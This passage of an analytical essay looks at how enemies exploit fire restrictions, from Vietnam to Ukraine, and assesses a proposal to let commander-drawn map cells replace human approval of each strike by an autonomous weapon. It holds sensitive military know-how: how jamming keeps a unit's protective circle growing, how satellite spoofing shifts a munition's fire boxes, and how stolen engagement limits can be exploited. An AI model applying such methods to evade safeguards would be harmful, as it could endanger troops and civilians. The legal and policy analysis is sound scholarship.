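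That November, at Landing Zone Albany, North Vietnamese troops ambushed an American battalion at such close range that it could not use the available artillery and aircraft for more than an hour. An estimated 151 Americans died. A month later, at Ap Nha Mat, another American battalion used rifles and machine guns to keep its attackers far enough away for artillery to fire on them. It lost 39 men, and the Viet Cong reportedly left about 300 dead, though American counts of enemy dead in that war were often too high.

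Thanh's men exploited the fact that American shells endanger Americans when they land too close. No headquarters could lift this limit, so the only remedy was to get farther from the enemy, and other American units tried to do so by pulling back. If software protects friendly troops by drawing a circle around each unit and enlarging it until the unit reports again, an attacker can shelter inside the circle in the same way, and he can keep it growing by jamming the unit's radio.

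### Borders and bad weather in Ukraine

In spring 2024 the United States did not allow Ukraine to use American weapons against targets inside Russia, and senior officials had said so publicly. Russia gathered about 50,000 troops in the three regions across the border, then attacked towards Kharkiv on 10 May. *Putin's Safe Space* (2024), an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, points out that Kharkiv is 40 kilometres from the border and that Russian glide bombs travel 40 to 60 kilometres. Russian aircraft could therefore bomb the city without leaving Russian airspace.

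The geography supports ISW's argument, although ISW was campaigning for Washington to change the policy, and Ukraine could still strike Russia with its own weapons and, from early May, with British ones. At the end of May, Washington eased the limit to allow fire at forces attacking Kharkiv or massing to do so, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024). Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) reports the institute's estimate that the change opened at most 16 per cent of the protected Russian ground.

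Russia also uses the border of a third country. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian forces could see Ukraine's lines of interceptor drones and sent attack drones round them through Belarus, according to Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy*. Kohanets, in *Zelenskyy*, dates the remark to 26 December. Yuri Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, said the drones "hug" the Belarusian border to complicate the defence, according to Nasha Niva's *Russia is creating sites for launching combat drones* (2026). He has also named Moldova, Transnistria and Romania as places the drones cross, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia uses Belarus to route Shahed drones*.

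An enemy can time his movements to unplanned gaps in coverage. A Ukrainian officer cited in ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into the city when fog or rain grounded drones, compared with no more than ten in fair weather. If a few hours of fog help an attacker that much, a pause in fire at the same hour each day would help him more, because he can plan for it.

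### Shields and the law

Some forces shelter beside people the law protects. In 2003 the Iraqi military used human shields, put equipment in protected sites and misused the Red Crescent emblem, according to the American research centre CNA (2018). In Bosnia, Serb forces held United Nations peacekeepers at an ammunition bunker, a radar site and other places that NATO aircraft might bomb.

Using human shields is unlawful in every kind of armed conflict. Under the ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields*, part of the Red Cross study of customary law, the offence requires placing civilians and military objectives together with the intention of preventing an attack. A mortar crew that stops beside a clinic because its truck broke down is therefore not using a shield, though it is endangering the patients. The offence covers both moving civilians to a military target, which the Practical Guide to Humanitarian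 Law's *Human shields* calls active shielding, and moving the target to the civilians, which it calls passive shielding. Bouchié de Belle notes that the side under attack must also take precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks.

An enemy's violation does not free the attacker from her own duties. Additional Protocol I states this in its article on civilians, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art. 51. Protection of the civilian population*. The captain owes the patients the same care as if the mortar had stopped there by accident. A mortar at one clinic also does not make the next clinic a target. Under the treaty rules listed by Just Security, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian building has a military use must presume that it has none.

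A no-fire area around a clinic stays in force when an enemy sets up a mortar there. The mortar is immediately a lawful target, but the headquarters' order still bars firing on it, apart from narrow exceptions for approved missions and troops under attack. The headquarters could cancel the entire no-fire area, but that would expose the clinic to fire from every battery in range, including crews who don't know about the mortar. Approving one mission against the mortar, with a weapon small enough for the job, limits the danger to that mission.

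A no-fire circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 79 hectares, while the clinic it protects might cover one, including its yard. The staff closed the other 78 hectares of fields and houses to fire because howitzer shells scatter fragments and sometimes miss. If an enemy mortar crew sets up 400 metres from the clinic, the law might well allow a precise strike that the circle forbids. The staff could shrink the no-fire circle to a radius of 150 metres and surround it with a restrictive fire area that allows only guided weapons out to 500 metres. This would take most of the shelter away from the enemy, but friendly crews would have two rules to remember, and people in the houses between the two circles would lose some protection.

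### One rule across a whole fleet

Munitions with the same software and settings apply the same limits, so an enemy who finds a gap in one can use it against all of them until somebody changes the settings. Camera images vary, so even identical munitions may classify a vehicle differently, but they will use exactly the same box edge, closing time and number of vehicles that counts as a convoy. Human crews with the same orders treat a doubtful target in slightly different ways, so an enemy who slips past one has learned little about the others. Uniform limits also help friendly troops predict what the munitions will do.

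Boulanin and colleagues note that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not choose the exact target, time or place of the attack. The enemy controls part of those surroundings. An enemy who knows the trigger can avoid it, or set it off with decoys to waste munitions. CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. The cars followed the rules of the road but failed to anticipate drivers who did not. Those drivers were not trying to exploit this weakness, but an enemy would look for such weaknesses deliberately.

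An enemy may learn a munition's limits quickly. One that lands without exploding may still hold them in memory, and an intruder in the operators' network can read them without capturing anything. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* describes hackers who followed Russian drone operators' flight paths, missions and internal chats from at least mid-2025 to February 2026 and passed them to Ukrainian forces. A stolen engagement envelope is useful for longer than a flight path, which is good for only one night, because it applies for as long as the fleet carries it.

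An enemy can also deceive satellite receivers with false position signals, which is called spoofing. Suppose a false signal makes a munition place itself 2 kilometres west of its true position. A truck 1 kilometre outside the eastern edge of the box will then appear to be 1 kilometre inside it. The no-fire circle around a clinic will also shift, covering a field 2 kilometres east of the patients. Ordinary navigation drift grows at a roughly known rate, so the software can leave a margin for it. A spoofing error can exceed that margin because the enemy chooses its size and direction, and the receiver may still indicate high accuracy.

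The Ukrainian reporting is a partial parallel. Anatol Hrapchynski, a military expert quoted by Nasha Niva, thinks electronic warfare is one reason Russian drones flying near Belarus stray across the border. He does not say whether the drones received false positions or lost the true ones.

### Replies and what they cost

A headquarters can keep its permissions short-lived and vary them, so that any pattern an enemy learns is already out of date. But friendly units must learn each change too. Suppose 12 units need the new times and each has a 98 per cent chance of receiving them promptly. The chance that all 12 do is only 78 per cent. With one change a day, at least one unit works from old times about one day in five. With six changes a day, this happens more than once a day on average.

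During Rolling Thunder, the rules changed so often that aircrews struggled to know what was allowed, and the Air Force's chief of staff thought they needed a five-page flip chart for Laos alone. Yet the North Vietnamese could still predict many strikes, because the closed areas funnelled aircraft along a few routes and Washington opened new targets in small steps.

A safer method is to vary when attackers may fire while keeping the restriction on friendly troops fixed. The corps could order everyone to stay out of a kill box from noon to six, then tell only the attackers which 40 minutes it will be open. Patrols would not need to know the 40-minute window to stay safe, and the enemy could not tell when to stay under cover. But friendly troops would lose the use of that ground for six hours, which would be too long during a fast advance.

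A force cannot hide that it avoids hospitals, but it can hide the width of its buffer or the speed above which its software treats an object as a missile. If it hides them from allies or neighbouring units, it risks another loss like that of the two Black Hawks in 1994, whose crews did not know which code to use. Secrecy also defeats limits meant to reassure somebody. Johnson's restrictions were partly a message to Beijing and Moscow, and could not have reassured either if kept secret. Similarly, families can shelter in a safe area only if they have been told about it.

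If someone can lift a restriction, a force has some way to respond when an enemy exploits it. But the response is delayed, as Ukraine found in May 2024. An autonomous munition also has to receive and verify the order lifting the restriction, and either step can fail while troops are under fire.

A munition can detect some spoofing by comparing the satellite signal with its inertial sensors and its camera's view of the ground. If they disagree, it holds fire. Missing a target is better than striking a clinic, but this rule also lets the enemy stop the munition from firing by sending a crude false signal. If the inertial estimate could be a kilometre out after half an hour, it cannot reveal a false shift of 500 metres. Matching the camera's view to a stored map could reveal the shift in daylight, over ground with enough landmarks.

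### Restrictions worth keeping

Ukraine has left Belarus alone although Russian drones fly along and across the Belarusian border. Ihnat says this is because Ukraine does not want to fight the Belarusians. The restriction helps some drones reach western Ukraine, but a war with Belarus would open another front hundreds of kilometres long. Drake, though angry at the rules in Vietnam, similarly concludes that they hampered the bombing but also helped keep China and the Soviet Union from intervening.

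Tighter restrictions sometimes do less harm to a force than its soldiers expect. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan tightened its procedures to reduce civilian casualties, partly by planning alternatives to artillery and air strikes before an operation began. CNA reports that civilian deaths fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or increase in friendly casualties. The evidence compares periods between which much else in the war changed, and it comes partly from the CNA author's own earlier studies, but it still counts against the assumption that every limit on fire gets more soldiers killed.

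*Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the commander's choice as one between killing civilians, which may deprive his operation of legitimacy, and accepting a military disadvantage. He first has to separate what the law requires from what his own side has added. He cannot give up the patients' protection, but he can reconsider the width of the buffer, the permitted weapons and the hours.

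The commander should estimate what lifting the restriction would gain, which is usually less than the harm the enemy does from behind it. Suppose a mortar crew near a clinic wounds three soldiers a week. If headquarters shrinks the restricted circle around the clinic, the crew may move to a walled orchard and wound two a week from there. The change would prevent one injury a week, and might give soldiers a chance to destroy the mortar if the crew is slow to leave. The commander has to weigh this against the danger to the patients and the loss of a place that local people trusted. He may also be able to attack the crew without changing the circle, since it has to leave for ammunition and a drone can wait for it on the road.

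The case for keeping a restriction changes when the enemy starts using it for something new. ISW accepted that the American limit might have had merits when it concerned long-range strikes deep into Russia, but argued that it made no sense once an invasion force was attacking from just across the border. A commander who keeps a restriction the enemy is exploiting should therefore decide in advance which enemy action would make him change it, and tell his staff to watch for that action. If Washington had decided in April that an attack on Kharkiv would end the limit there, Ukrainian rocket crews could have fired on the first day of the offensive instead of waiting about three weeks.

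## Whether a drawn limit can stand in for human judgment

A commander can judge a situation before it arises by deciding which enemy move would make him lift a restriction. In August 2026 Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposed that such judgments replace human approval of each strike by an autonomous weapon. The commander would judge the place, and the weapon would find the targets there. Carey made the case in an essay for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy.

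### Carey's proposal

To approve each strike, an operator needs a link to the weapon, time to decide and enough attention. Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has removed all three. Jamming often cuts the link, so the operator's part may end when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact. Where links survive, operators say there are more attacks than they can properly review. If an operator approves a machine's target in a few seconds, Carey says, the machine has made the decision and the operator has only signed off on it. He therefore wants the law to attach responsibility to decisions that commanders can make slowly and with enough information.

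One such decision is which program to use. The program sets the classes of target a weapon may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. Aegis crews already make this kind of choice. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested that commanders also assign weights to the items on a law-of-war checklist, which the machine would apply and log.

Carey thinks the choice of program is not enough. An attack drone may cross an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy ground in one flight. A program cautious enough for the village loses most of the benefit of autonomy when the drone is over empty ground, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing the program during the flight.

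He therefore ties the program to the map. Each type of weapon would carry certified ratings of how far its users can trust it to carry out each program. Commanders would give every part of their area a risk class and an autonomy ceiling, the most that a weapon with a given rating may do there without a person. Each ceiling would apply for a set period. Staffs would load the map before launch, and the weapon would change its own mode when it crossed a line or a period ended. Without a valid entry, it would drop to its most restrictive mode.

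At 14:10, part of the map for the captain's brigade might look like this:

| Cell | What the staff know | Weapon with a low rating | Weapon with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | No civilians or friendly troops, valid 14:00 to 14:40 | May attack rocket launchers alone | May attack rocket launchers alone |
| Clinic | Patients and staff inside | An operator decides | May attack alone if its rating is high enough |
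| Wood | Entry expired at 14:00 | Most restrictive mode | Most restrictive mode |

The American Mind's proposal to put autonomous weapons under the air defenders' statuses relied on a commander's sense of how cluttered a place is. Carey improves on this by adding a tested rating for the weapon. His scheme also leaves a record, so after a bad strike investigators could find out who classified the cell and when, whether the classification was correct, and whether the weapon's rating came from honest testing.

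### The argument as five premises

Carey's case depends on five claims:

1. The law asks commanders for human judgment about the context of an attack.
2. Classifying a place for a period is such a judgment.
3. The classification still holds when the weapon fires.
4. The machine keeps to the classification.
5. Inside the cell, the machine tells targets from everything else well enough.

If all five are true, a commander who signs the map has done what the law asks, even though he never sees the target.

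### Does the law ask about the place or the target?

Carey argues that two central duties, to attack only military objectives and to avoid excessive civilian harm, depend largely on judging where civilians are and what a strike in that location puts at risk.

Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the law says about the person or object, and establishing which actual person or object is the target. Sari concludes that the duty continues until somebody or something has picked out that target. An operator who sends a weapon to search for any rocket launcher therefore cannot complete the duty when activating it.

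According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests instead that the operator must finish verifying before launch. On that view, Carey's map is not enough unless the commander already knows that everything in the cell that matches the target description is a military objective. Sari's reading makes the map easier to rely on, because part of the verification can happen after launch. But the machine would then carry out part of a legal precaution, so a recognition error would matter legally as well as technically.

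A map can do part of the work in NATO's procedure for planned strikes. As Sari describes the procedure, political leaders first decide which kinds of target may be attacked. Staffs then develop candidate targets, check that they are lawful and weigh the expected civilian harm, and commanders approve a list. The crew must still positively identify the target before firing. Carey's cell, with its permitted target class, resembles the early stages of this process, but the machine makes the final identification.

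The first premise is therefore only partly true. The law requires judgment about the place, but also a check on the specific target.

### Is drawing a cell a judgment?

An officer who studies drone footage of some fields, reads the latest reports on residents and signs a 40-minute entry is exercising judgment, probably more than an operator with 20 seconds per target. The difficulty is the number of cells he has to classify.

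The captain's brigade holds an area of 10 by 20 kilometres. If the staff divide it into one-kilometre squares and spend three minutes on each, one pass over the map takes ten hours. If entries expire after two hours, five officers would have to do this full time. Squares half as wide would need 20 officers. Carey would welcome maps drafted by software once it classifies cells better than people do, as long as people still make the decision. But an officer who accepts 200 drafted cells in ten minutes has three seconds for each, and is doing what Carey criticises operators for.

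The staff can avoid this by leaving every cell closed unless they need it. Opening ten cells takes half an hour. The second premise is then plausible, but the scheme covers only a few chosen places, whereas Carey wants it to cover every part of the commander's area.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that US policy should treat software that selects targets and directs force as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, a program that drafted the cells might need a review similar to that for the munitions restricted by them.

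A risk class also can't determine whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, because that depends on the target's military value. If a cell contains one occupied farmhouse, destroying a launcher about to fire on a town may justify a risk to the family that destroying a parked fuel truck would not. A separate ceiling for each class of target would help, and Omand's weights would help more, but either way the commander has to guess a target's value hours before the attack.

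This matters most in the clinic's cell, where Carey would let a weapon with a high enough rating attack by itself. A rating for recognising launchers can't show whether attacking a particular launcher is worth the danger to the patients. Commanders should reserve full autonomy for cells without civilians, where there is no such danger to weigh.

### Civilians who arrive later

Even a correct classification describes the cell only at the time the staff looked. Suppose a civilian vehicle drives through a cell once every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters is 8 per cent in ten minutes, 28 per cent in 40 minutes and 95 per cent in six hours. The staff may also have missed people who were there from the start, such as a family sheltering in a cellar.

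Carey's best reply is that his entries expire, and a commander can make the window as short as the traffic requires. A commander who accepts a 5 per cent chance that a vehicle enters could set a window of about six minutes on this road, or nearly two and a half hours on a track that sees one vehicle every two days. Carey does not tie the length of the window to the traffic, but he should, because a standard period would be too long for the road or needlessly short for the track. The law gives little guidance on the length. Sari cites a 2021 study that treats it as an open question how long an assessment stays valid after someone activates the weapon.

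The commander can also control the environment in which the weapon is used. Boulanin and colleagues, in their 2020 study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, count this as a separate type of control. An army can restrict the weapon to areas without civilians, or keep civilians out for the whole operation. Keeping them out requires guards or warnings, and the enemy can also use a warning to avoid the area.

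The setting helps Carey's argument. He cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Few civilian vehicles will cross such ground by chance, but those that enter may be evacuating people, and they look much like military transport on camera.

### The formation that scatters

The classification can also fail when nobody new enters the cell. In Noah Tan's analysis in Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive.

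Suppose ten tanks were in the middle of a 9-kilometre square when the brigade approved the attack. If each drives away from the centre at 12 kilometres an hour, it is 4 kilometres out after 20 minutes and still inside the square. The swarm finds 13 tanks there, and all of them pass the checks on place, time and target class. Three never belonged to the formation, but the software can't distinguish them from the other ten. One of the three might be a captured tank with a friendly crew.

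The swarm is still inside its boundary, but the tank formation that the commander approved as a target no longer exists. According to Tan, searching for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the commander's approval of the formation. If the swarm then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander was responsible.

Carey could answer that his commander approves attacks on tanks as a class, not on a particular formation, in a place he has judged safe for such attacks. The approval would then still hold when the tanks scatter. That answer is consistent, but it changes what the commander has authorised. Under US policy, a swarm that hunts any tank in a square is an autonomous weapon rather than a semi-autonomous one, even if a commander drew the square.

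A brigade that wants to attack only the formation can make its approval depend on the tanks staying together. For example, the swarm might attack only while at least six tanks are within a kilometre of one another, and otherwise ask an operator or leave. The enemy could then save its tanks by scattering them, at least until a person approved new targets.

### Keeping to the map and recognising the target

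Engineers can make a machine follow its map much more reliably than they can make it recognise a tank. The main difficulties are navigation drift and lost links, which call for wide buffers that conflict with the fine detail that makes Carey's classification useful. If a weapon's position could be wrong by a kilometre and the cells are one kilometre wide, a weapon that places itself in the middle of one cell might be in any of nine, and has to apply the strictest of their ceilings. If the staff restrict one cell in ten, scattered at random, all nine are open only 39 per cent of the time. Cells should therefore be several times wider than the navigation error, but wider cells are more likely to contain a house.

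How well the machine must recognise targets depends on the cell. On ground that really has no civilians or friendly troops, a mistake usually wastes a munition on a wreck or a decoy. But Carey defines a low-risk cell only by the absence of those two groups, and such a cell may still contain others whom the law protects, including enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded, and enemy ambulances and their crews. A low-risk class should therefore allow attacks on equipment but not on people, and the same distinction would make weapons control statuses safer for machines. Boulanin and colleagues similarly say that ethical considerations may demand further limits on weapons used against people.

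A rating can also become outdated if, for example, the enemy starts covering his launchers with netting and logs a month after testers certify that a weapon recognises them. The certificate therefore needs an expiry date, as the cell does. Carey concedes that certified ratings guarantee nothing by themselves, but says armies must take on the challenge of certification even though it will never be perfect.

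### What the older measures were for

Carey describes his scheme as an extension of familiar measures. Kill boxes, no-fire areas and minefields already make a commander's judgment about a place binding on the weapons used there, so an autonomy ceiling would be one more limit marked on the same map.

The strongest objection to letting a drawn limit stand in for human judgment is that armies created most permissive measures to coordinate their own units. A corps that opens a kill box has judged that its own forces are out of the way, but it leaves the pilot to decide whether to attack a truck inside it. A weapon that treats the open box as sufficient context for attack therefore relies on a judgment about the target that nobody has made.

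A no-fire area around a hospital reflects a judgment about civilians, but it is a prohibition. The older measures are therefore a much better precedent for prohibiting a machine from attacking in an area than for permitting it to.

Minefields are the closest precedent for permission, because nobody looks at the target before a mine explodes. Deveraux also cites them as one of three missions in which the US military has long left part of the killing to machines. But most states have since banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because the mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and stay dangerous for years after the fighting. A munition that attacks only vehicles and disarms itself after 40 minutes avoids much of that problem, unlike one that targets people.

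Carey can reply that his cells would be new designations, which a commander classifies with civilians in mind. That reply holds only if staffs assess each cell afresh. A staff under pressure, with a kill box already on the screen, will be tempted to load it unchanged. Doctrine could forbid this by requiring a separate, signed assessment of civilian presence before any existing measure is used as permission for a machine to act.

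### How many attacks

A kill box has a defined area, time period and owner, but no maximum number of attacks. It hardly needed one with human crews, because aircraft and crews were limited in number. Pilots also reported what they had hit, so a commander who disliked the reports could close the box.

A hundred munitions without a communications link send no reports. Suppose each attack in a cell has a 2 per cent chance of hitting something civilian. After four attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is about 8 per cent. After 200, it is 98 per cent, and the average number of mistakes is four. The commander may have judged the risk of a single attack acceptable, but drawing the limit on a map did not require a judgment about 200.

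The total damage can also exceed the commander's military aims. A commander who meant to slow an enemy withdrawal might not want to destroy every vehicle in it, especially if his government hopes for a cease-fire.

This is the easiest of the gaps to close. Carey could add a maximum to each cell, and the brigade would enforce it by limiting how many munitions it launches. But armies want autonomous weapons partly so they can use them in large numbers, so someone senior to the launching unit should set the maximum. Staffs should also estimate civilian harm for the whole launch as well as for each attack.

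### A decision for each attack, or for each mission

Many critics reject any scheme in which the last human decision comes before the weapon has found its target. A person who sees the target just before the attack can notice something nobody foresaw, such as a child climbing out of a truck. Requiring a person to approve each strike also means that somebody has decided on each death, and it limits the total number of strikes, even with no cap marked on the map, because one operator can approve only so many an hour.

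Carey answers that jamming removes the person anyway, and that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. The second claim goes too far. He himself notes that fibre-optic drones have a link nobody can jam, and that operators can still approve attacks deliberately where the enemy jams less. Where jamming does cut the link, a strict rule would still have an effect, because it would forbid the attack. The two sides disagree about whether an army may use a weapon at all if it cannot put a person in contact with it. An army that accepts such a limit gives up targets to an enemy who may not accept it. That is a serious military disadvantage, but it does not show that a limit drawn on a map is an adequate substitute for human judgment.

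Critics also doubt the institution that would issue the ratings. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's limits on military use of its products, including a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes this as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. A contract dispute is only indirect evidence of how officials would test weapons. Still, Carey's scheme depends on honest certification, and an outside tester would make it easier to trust.

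Deveraux, in his January 2026 study for the US Army War College, goes further than Carey in the other direction. He argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. He wants US policy to rest on four elements:

- *Certification* means training and certifying the people who plan for and use the weapons, whereas Carey certifies the machines.
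- *Authority* comes from an ordinary planning process. If a trained staff has planned a lawful attack, that is judgment enough to launch, and he warns against keeping the decision at unnecessarily high levels.
- *Restrictions* include some general limits on targets and situations, but mostly come from a checklist that staffs complete for each mission.
- *Accountability* requires units to report and investigate attacks that go wrong, perhaps through a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

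His checklist covers one mission instead of one cell, so it could catch things that a risk class misses. His database would also provide evidence that Carey's ratings need, since tests never cover everything that happens in war. But careful planning does not keep a cell empty, so his framework depends on the third premise as much as Carey's does.

Boulanin and colleagues would combine limits on the weapon with control of the environment and human supervision that allows someone to intervene where necessary. In their view, the law requires the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. Carey's map limits place and time and encourages commanders to choose empty ground, but it has no supervision in the conditions where the classification is hardest to keep up to date.

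### What the Pentagon requires

Carey's cells would be one way to meet the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), which limits engagements to the time frame and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. But because that limit depends on what they intended, a weapon that stays inside a badly chosen area satisfies it. Other rules, including the law of war, have to prevent the commander from choosing badly.

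The directive also does not specify who may draw the area, on what evidence or for how long. It covers the use of weapons as well as their development, but Deveraux finds that it describes testing and senior approval in detail and offers little guidance to the units that would launch the weapons.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no formal definition. Just Security reports that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. The Cove quotes wording that is no more precise from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). Whether a commander who used Carey's map had met any of these standards would be open to dispute.

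The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It also requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost its link, so Carey's weapons would meet this requirement only if a limit loaded before launch counted as corrective action, which is a strained reading of the definition. The new directive would have to specify whether such a limit counts.

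In a letter that June, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire. He questioned whether the Pentagon could analyse the risks in 90 days and warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded systems. An ally might then withdraw American basing or overflight rights. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a separate effort in Congress to write its own rules.

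The 90 days ended on 3 September. News coverage up to early December 2026 gives no sign of a revised directive, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity. The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new command for drones and robotic weapons.

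### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. The UN's 2023 New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. By July 2026, according to Just Security, the talks had not produced one, partly because governments disagree about what to ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* nevertheless describes a growing number of states and campaign groups asking for regulation or a ban.

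In its 2023 report, the group of government experts that runs the talks agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Carey's map covers the first three, but neither it nor the older control measures limit scale.

The chair's draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the operator. Whether this covers Carey's weapons depends on what counts as selecting. If selecting means finding a particular launcher, the machine alone does it, and the definition covers a weapon that follows his map. If selecting includes choosing the class of target and the place, the commander has already done part of it, and a government could argue that a person had intervened and that the weapon fell outside the text.

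Sari would avoid the dispute by basing the definition on how the operator and the machine divide the work. A government that used Carey's map would then have to state what its commander had decided, what it had left to the weapon, and how old the commander's information was when the weapon fired.
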